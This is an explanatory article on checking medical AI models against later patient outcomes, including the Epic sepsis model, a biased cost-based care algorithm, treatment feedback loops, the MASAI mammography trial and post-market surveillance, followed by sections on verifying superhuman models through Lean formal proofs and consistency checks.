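If a model and a radiologist both miss a cancer, comparing the model's answer with the radiologist's report won't reveal the error. The cancer may still be found later, when the patient develops symptoms. Outcomes such as a biopsy result, a death or a cancer found between screenings can therefore reveal the expert's mistakes as well as the model's. Checking against these outcomes also requires few new expert labels, because doctors establish most of them during ordinary care.

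### What outcomes cost

Doctors at a breast-screening clinic biopsy only women they have recalled. Like a review of flagged scans, these biopsies reveal false alarms but not missed cancers, which the clinic can find only by waiting to see which women are later diagnosed.

Outcomes can take years to observe, and the model may have changed by then. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an outcome that comes sooner, as an early warning. For example, a hospital could monitor a model that predicts 30-day survival by checking how well it predicts five-day survival. However, the model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting deaths in the first five days as well as before.

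Some patients also move away or go to another hospital. If the clinic loses touch with a random fifth of the women, it can correct for this by scaling up the number of missed cancers it finds. But if women with missed cancers are more likely to go elsewhere, the scaled-up number will still be too low, and the model will look better than it is. A regional or national cancer registry, where one exists, largely solves this problem.

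### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model at their own hospital, which already held the model's scores and the records of what happened to each patient. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays studied. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were in patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged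 about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

The researchers identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and clinical criteria in the records, so they didn't need a specialist to review every patient. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful to patients.

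Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, and removed the model's later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
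|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first and last AUCs should both be read with some caution. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital about three times as long as the others, which probably inflated the 0.87. When only scores from before treatment counted, patients with sepsis had the shorter period, because clinicians usually suspected sepsis early in the stay. That could explain how the AUC fell below 0.5. Sensitivity doesn't depend on the patients without sepsis, though, and the model had flagged only a fifth of sepsis cases before clinicians began to act.

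Epic objected that the 2021 study had not calibrated the model to the hospital's patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. But other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. Two came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, but the third covered nine other hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

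In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Each health system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

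This is a clear improvement, but the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the new model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

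US health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients are the ones who need help.

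A large academic hospital gave the researchers the inputs, scores and prediction target of the algorithm it used, along with the later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Outsiders rarely get this information, which let the researchers compare the same scores with two different outcomes.

The algorithm looked fair when checked against cost, but not when checked against health. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients at the same score.

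About $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. The true gap may be larger than measured, because patients who see doctors less often also have fewer illnesses on record.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. But that simulation chose patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained their own algorithms, which are a better guide to what changing the target can achieve. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was cost and 26.7% Black when it was chronic illness.

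The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker only after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version of the algorithm.

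None of this required new expert labels, but someone had to realise that cost was the wrong outcome. More cost data would only have made the algorithm look more reliable.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Outcomes become harder to interpret once doctors act on a model's predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a dangerous event unless someone treats them. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat everyone it flags. The more events they prevent, the worse the model appears:

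| Share of flagged events prevented | Events among flagged patients | Events among other patients | Measured sensitivity | Flags that look right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 53% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 27% |
| Three quarters | 20 | 20 | 50% | 13% |
| All | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the model and the treatment have saved 80 patients, but every warning looks false in the records. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off.

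The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, but only 40 of them would die with intensive treatment. If doctors believe the prediction and withhold that treatment, 70 might die. The model then looks right about 70 patients instead of 40 because its prediction led to 30 more deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and keep a good AUC. A drop in AUC after a model goes into use can be a good sign.

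Alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having the outcome. In the test of Epic's new version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted clinicians to do both could therefore make its own prediction look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of alerts in general. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated were not counted as having it, so this outcome could not reveal all of the clinicians' mistakes.

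Successful treatment can't explain most of the misses in the 2021 study, though it could have made the old version look worse than it was. The 1,709 patients whose sepsis the model missed had received no alert that could have changed their care. If the model's true sensitivity had been 80%, they would have been a fifth of about 8,500 patients heading for sepsis. Doctors would then have had to prevent about 6,000 of those cases after only 6,971 alerts.

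### Withholding alerts and modelling treatment

One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) describes this as a continuous or recurring trial. Such a trial gives accurate estimates, but once clinicians rely on the output, withholding it may put patients at risk.

In the example above, measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 events, so the hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 620 patients. The model would have flagged about 50 of those 62 events, and if treatment prevents three quarters, about 37 patients would suffer avoidable harm. Fewer would be harmed if doctors noticed the danger without an alert, but their treatment would then again prevent some of the events the hospital needs to count. Withholding alerts is easier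 to justify before anyone knows whether they help, or when a programme has too few places for everyone the model flags.

The other remedy is to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose doctors treat 100 of the 150 flagged patients, chosen more or less at random. About 27 of the 50 untreated patients will have the event. Counting each untreated patient three times gives about 80 events, which is how many there would have been if no one had been treated. This is called *inverse probability weighting* because each patient's weight is one divided by the chance of remaining untreated.

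However, doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. If they recognise the sickest patients and treat 65 of the 80 who are heading for an event, only 15 events occur among the untreated. Multiplying by three gives 45, and the estimated sensitivity is 69% instead of 80%. Analysts can correct for this by calculating separate weights for patients of similar severity, but only if the records contain the information that led doctors to treat some patients and not others. The correction also fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because it relies on flagged patients who went untreated.

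Developers can also account for treatment when they first design a model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends models that predict a patient's outcome under a particular treatment, so that a change in treatment doesn't automatically make the prediction wrong. Ideally, developers would train these models on data from randomised trials, because ordinary hospital records have the same problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment.

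### A trial with 106,000 women

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty by comparing outcomes for patients whose doctors use the model with outcomes for patients whose doctors don't, without checking whether each prediction came true. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, one such trial in Sweden.

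The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other, an AI tool determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI tool missed.

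The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the exact size of each group, and the approximate number of cancers follows from the published rates:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

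The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did, but they did not show that AI lowers it. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive results.

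Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening, or would never have caused symptoms. Similar cancers in the other group remained undiscovered and so did not count as misses, which makes the rise in sensitivity harder to interpret. Finding the extra cancers earlier may help some women, but interval cancers are the better test of whether AI catches dangerous tumours that radiologists would miss.

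The trial is strong evidence that this way of screening is safe on average in Sweden. It doesn't measure the AI tool on its own, because radiologists made the final decisions. The results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined.

Even a trial this large shows little about small subgroups. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). If a tenth of the cancers in each arm of the trial were in these women, the margin of error for that difference would be about 21 points, nearly twice the difference.

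Interval cancers are rarer still. A group that made up 5% of the women would have about four or five interval cancers in each arm of the trial. If there were four without AI and eight with it, the researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 40% of the time if AI made no difference. A trial would need roughly 550,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in that group.

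The calculation also assumes that the researchers know which women belong to the group. If AI made radiologists worse at finding an unusual type of tumour that nobody had recorded separately, improvements elsewhere could easily hide the decline.

But the trial gives experts a short list of cases to examine. A radiologist could review the screening mammograms of the roughly 82 women in the AI group who had interval cancers and look for shared features. Without the outcomes, the radiologist would have to find those mammograms among tens of thousands that everyone had called normal.

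## Compare who found the known failures, and how

Metadata, edited images, expert reading, written reports and later outcomes have each exposed failures, and the table lists 16 of the best documented of them. "Academics" includes researchers at hospitals that use the product, and "yes" in the last column means specialists judged cases specifically for the study.

| Failure | Who found it | Type of model | What exposed it | New expert labels? |
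|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models recognised the hospital | Academics | Research | Hospital on record | No |
| Hip-fracture model recognised the circumstances of care | Academics | Research | Scanner, department and other facts on record | No |
| Chest X-ray models missed more disease in some groups of patients | Academics | Research | Age, sex, race and insurance on record | No |
| Pathology models recognised the hospital that supplied a slide | Academics | Research | Hospital on record | No |
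| COVID-19 models relied on markers and posture | Academics | Research | Images from other hospitals, edited images | No |
| Skin-cancer model treated coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion | Academics | Research | Edited images | No |
| Pancreatic-cancer model worked without the pancreas | Academics | Research | Altered scans | No |
| Mammography model missed distorted tissue | Academics | Research | Findings that radiologists had recorded during screening | No |
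| Collapsed-lung model missed patients without a chest drain | Academics | Research | A radiologist's reading of the errors | Yes |
| A second hip-fracture model missed subtle fractures | Academics | Research | A radiologist's labels for fracture type | Yes |
| Sepsis model missed two thirds of cases | Academics | Sold | Diagnoses and treatment in patient records | No |
| Care-programme algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs | Academics | Sold | Later illnesses and race on record | No |
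| Lung-clot tool missed more clots than in its FDA test | Academics | Sold | Written reports | No |
| Brain-bleed tool raised more false alarms on one brand of scanner | Academics | Sold | Written reports, scanner on record, review of 200 scans | Yes |
| Mammography tool flagged nearly half of scans after an upgrade | Hospital staff | Sold | Share of scans flagged | No |
| Lung-nodule tool changed its measurements after an update | Hospital staff | Sold | Old and new versions run on the same scans | No |

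Academics found 14 of the 16 failures, and hospital staff found the other two. Ten were in research models and six in commercial products. Only three required new expert labels to find. The list is hand-picked and covers several fields and methods, so these counts can't show how common each kind of failure is.

No maker or regulator found any of the 16 known failures. Makers have probably found others before sale and fixed them without telling anyone. The maker of the care-programme algorithm confirmed the algorithm's failure only after researchers contacted the company.

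### Did the cost of labels decide what researchers found?

Thirteen of the 16 failures were found without new expert labels, as one would expect if researchers mostly looked where labels were already available. The best evidence for this explanation is the mammography model that missed distorted tissue. Radiologists had already recorded that finding, so researchers could check it as easily as age or race, and it turned out to matter much more.

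Access to models and data is a rival explanation, and it accounts well for which models researchers tested. All six failures in sold products were found with data from hospitals or radiology practices that used the products. Outsiders without such a partner have little information to work with. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, point out that makers don't have to publish the evidence they give to regulators. Most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI, and the UK's public register doesn't disclose device names.

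But access can't explain which checks researchers ran on a model they already had. Anyone who downloaded ChestX-ray14 could compare a model's results for men and women, or for patients with and without a chest drain, but only the drain comparison required somebody to look at the images.

Public datasets also shaped the list. At least six of the ten failures in research models came from studies that used public images, which often came with the patient's age and sex or the name of the hospital. Datasets included these details partly because expert labels are scarce, so their makers published the columns that were easy to provide. The concentration of failures in radiology, 12 of the 16, more simply reflects the field's large share of AI devices. Radiology accounts for 78% of those the FDA has cleared, according to Lunde.

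Journals may be more likely to publish a surprising failure than an audit that found nothing. That bias would favour the chest-drain finding at least as much as a finding of a difference between men and women, so it doesn't explain why so few failures came from expert reading. It could still keep many findings out of print. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a journal article for the mammography upgrade but none for the lung-nodule tool, where the evidence came from an internal audit. Other hospitals may have similar findings that they never published.

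The three failures that did require expert labels suggest that the price of a label was often not the main obstacle. A radiologist would need only minutes to read the cases that the second hip-fracture model missed. Once somebody had thought of labelling chest drains, people without medical training could do it. The earlier studies lacked a specialist who looked at the errors and recognised a dangerous pattern.

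A failure can be linked to a recorded fact and still require expert labels to find, as with the brain-bleed tool. The scanner's brand was already on record, but the researchers needed radiologists to establish which of the tool's flags were wrong.

Cost also doesn't explain why makers publish so few comparisons that would be nearly free. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices. Only 134 summaries included the patients' age, and 25 included their race or ethnicity. Makers may have run the comparisons privately, but buyers can't tell whether they did.

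The cost of labels therefore explains part of the pattern, mainly which checks people ran on publicly available models. For commercial products, access and the lack of any duty to publish matter more.

### Few known failures may mean little looking

A failure enters the literature only if somebody looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Suppose 30% of models do much worse at some hospitals and 30% do much worse on some clinical subgroup, such as subtle fractures. Researchers test 100 models for differences between hospitals but pay experts to label subgroups for only ten. If every check works, they will find 30 failures by hospital and three by subgroup. Failures by hospital would then seem ten times as common in the published cases, although both kinds are equally common.

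Dividing the failures by the number of models checked would correct this, but nobody knows that number. Researchers also choose which models to check, and may pick ones they already suspect.

The few expert checks with published results suggest that the count is low at least partly because little checking has been done. Radiologists labelled clinical subgroups for the collapsed-lung model, the second hip-fracture model, a limb X-ray model and a commercial chest X-ray product. The first three each performed much worse on at least one subgroup, although faulty labels partly explained the gap for limb X-rays. The commercial product showed no large drop. Three out of four is a high rate, but these models were not a random sample.

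Random expert audits of products on the market would give a better answer. An auditor would randomly select products from a regulator's list and patients from hospitals that use them, then have specialists label the important clinical subgroups. The auditor would also compare results by hospital, age and sex, so that both kinds of failure had the same chance of being found. The auditor would have to publish every result, including those for products that passed.

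Auditing as few as 30 randomly chosen products would be informative. If all 30 passed, the rule of three implies that at most about 10% of products have a weakness the audit could detect. If each audit took 20 hours, as in the earlier collapsed-lung example with films chosen from written reports, all 30 would take 600 hours and cost about €22,000 at the German wage of €37 an hour. Using senior specialists or testing for rarer conditions would cost more, but a regulator or a large health system could still afford the reading. Getting permission to use the products' predictions and the patients' images might be harder.

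Auditors should also have specialists read a random sample of each product's errors, in case a weak subgroup isn't on the list.

### How much monitoring takes place

According to an often-repeated figure, only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* uses this figure to argue for regular statistical tests that need few labels, and describes existing monitoring as "manual, sporadic, and reactive". The figure appears to come from Muralidharan and colleagues, who found a prospective study for surveillance after release in 62 of the 692 public summaries. This finding is narrower, because a maker can monitor a product without running such a study or mentioning it in the summary. But it shows that the public can rarely check what a maker has planned.

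In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This suggests that tests before sale missed problems that soon became obvious in use.

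In that study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link. There were 43 recalls among 903 devices, and devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate about 1.4 times as high as devices with such studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

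Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of incident reports and the safety notices that 18 European countries publish. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices. Makers recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalls. Incident reports and safety notices evidently give little warning even of problems serious enough for a recall.

Recalls also reveal more about machines than about diagnostic software. Makers recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2% of software-only products. And a device on the FDA's list doesn't necessarily make diagnoses. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries, about a quarter of which are scanners and other imaging systems. In these, AI typically helps with the imaging, for example by reducing noise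 or positioning the patient.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The article states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its own table add up to only 82%.

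A large number of reports doesn't mean a product is dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that some makers may be more diligent about reporting, and many reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by its users. The reports also lack details that would help reveal a pattern. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third had no date.

Reports about individual patients are a poor way to find a weakness that affects a group. Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a *failure mode*, which recurs under certain conditions. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease,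 something is wrong, but no report about a single patient would show it.

Doctors see far more disagreements with AI than these databases suggest. At the 2026 European radiology congress, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that the small number of published reports would make AI look "incredibly safe", but that radiologists may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of cases, many of them harmless (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*). This is one speaker's estimate, but it is not far from the 3.1% disagreement rate in the study of Aidoc's lung-clot tool. Most such disagreements harm nobody and don't need to be reported to a regulator, but that study alone found 373 of them, compared with 943 incident reports for all the devices that Babic and colleagues examined.

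Harvey's consultancy, Hardian Health, has also looked for incident reports about AI software sold without a physical device. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists ten product categories, covering 244 devices, that have no incident report or recall in the US. Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the last, which is by far the most plausible for software that hospitals use widely. But the count of zero is probably too low, because Babic and colleagues list two reports for one of the ten categories, software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list.

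Some hospitals could soon collect disagreements more systematically. Carey describes a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI result in the software they already use to view scans. Harvey argued that trends matter more than single cases, because a tool probably has a problem if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with it, whereas a lone dissenter may be wrong. Collecting rejections this way would supply expert judgements with almost no extra work for radiologists, but it would miss errors that the radiologist shared, and somebody would still have to review the rejected results.

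### Products that may not suit children

A patient's age is almost always on record, so checking a model on children should be easy if the test data include them. Yet buyers often can't find out whether a product is suitable for children. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a review that found this unclear for 41% of devices. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the official statements of intended use for 948 AI devices and found that 565 (60%) didn't mention age. Only 42 gave a specific age range that included patients under 18, and another 102 referred to all ages or to children in general terms.

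AI devices labelled for use in children haven't necessarily been tested on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites figures for 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Makers had included children in the validation data for 28 of them and had used only adults for 22. No information was available for the other 99.

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, researchers trained models on four collections of adult chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under 11, the younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Adjusting the images' contrast didn't solve the problem. To find this error, the researchers needed only each child's age and the knowledge that the children were healthy.

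Commercial products can fail children too. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned of an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The warning concerned tools that set the order in which radiologists read scans, so a missed bleed may delay the child's diagnosis. The Royal College recommends that hospitals get written confirmation from the maker of which ages it has tested a product on.

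### What the law requires

US law requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, while individual doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. In a 2025 draft guidance document, the FDA also said that makers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

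In the UK, device makers must run a surveillance system that is proportionate to the device's risk and monitors its performance. Hospitals must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. For each product, they record the company, brand, current version and years of installation, which would help staff link a sudden change in results to an update. The Royal College of Radiologists describes regular audits, but these are professional guidance, not a specific legal duty.

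EU law requires makers to publish safety notices when they correct a problem with a device, and to submit periodic safety reports. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that the EU's AI Act also requires continuous performance monitoring for high-risk systems, which include medical software. The Act lets makers define what counts as a deterioration in performance. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026).

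None of these duties, as the sources describe them, requires a maker or hospital to have specialists label a random sample of cases. Babic and colleagues propose that makers update the FDA every three months on changes in a product's use and performance, including differences between groups of patients. That would expose many failures linked to recorded facts such as age or race, but not those in hidden subgroups.

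## Check a model that outperforms the experts

Having specialists label a random sample of cases works only if they can tell which answers are right. When a model outperforms them, the ways to check it depend on what they can still do.

Experts can judge the answer for most medical images, but they are scarce. Each radiologist behind the 2026 chest X-ray benchmark could interpret a film without help, but getting enough readings was difficult.

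In other cases, experts can verify an answer they could not have produced. For more than fifty years, mathematicians have looked for the fastest way to multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices. For tables with n rows, the obvious method takes about n³ operations, and by 2024 the best known method took about n^2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that several researchers soon reproduced the result with their own arguments. Less than four weeks after OpenAI's paper, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method to other specialists.

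Sometimes no expert can judge a model's answer directly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument and that nobody can explain all of it. Yet within a day, mathematicians had strong grounds to accept the proof, because programs had checked every step.

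### Let a program check the proof

Alpöge wrote the proof in *Lean*, a language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a sound kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take enormous effort. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

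Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's proof. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent kernels accepted the proof. The statement already existed in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where specialists had vetted it. People therefore had to judge only a short definition, while programs checked the 17 million lines of code.

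A formal proof can still mislead through its definitions. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

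That mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true, but only because there are no such primes. If a faulty definition describes objects that don't exist, a kernel will correctly accept worthless proofs about them.

Some definitions are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The terms in the theorem's statement take about 5,600 lines of code to define, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, because it would probably have been impossible to prove that a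 wrong list was complete.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result in these cases, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

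OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof, but this is weak evidence in favour of formal proofs. The shared error makes the three withdrawals little more than one event, and about 55% of all the papers had no Lean code, so one event would fall among the unchecked papers more often than not. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that Lean's kernel checks every sign. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

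In November, OpenAI proved that no method for multiplying matrices can beat an exponent of 2.25. The paper's main theorem covers methods that use division, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The difference barely affects the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite fields such as the real numbers. Someone still had to read both statements to notice the difference. By 5 December, a small independent site had rebuilt the formal proof and checked it with two proof-checking kernels, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

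Kernels can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how one kernel accepted a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. The developers fixed the bug within days, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of these has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all the kernels that checked it.

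The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because mathematicians have accepted many long proofs after far less checking. The objection about understanding is stronger, because a kernel's check doesn't explain why a theorem is true or help anyone extend the method. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data, and says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results.

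Formal proof works only for claims that someone can state exactly, such as the claim that a piece of software never reads outside its own memory. Nobody can write "this patient has a collapsed lung" as a theorem about the pixels of an X-ray.

### Look for answers that contradict each other

A model's answers can contradict each other even when nobody can check them one by one. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and a 40% chance of rain at the weekend, we can tell without knowing the weather that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

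*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a method. The tester writes a rule for how the correct answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way, then searches for inputs where the model's answers break the rule. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which.

Their clearest test was on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, turning the board around can't change who is winning, so Leela's rating shouldn't change either. The table gives the share of positions where it did:

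| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or mirror the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
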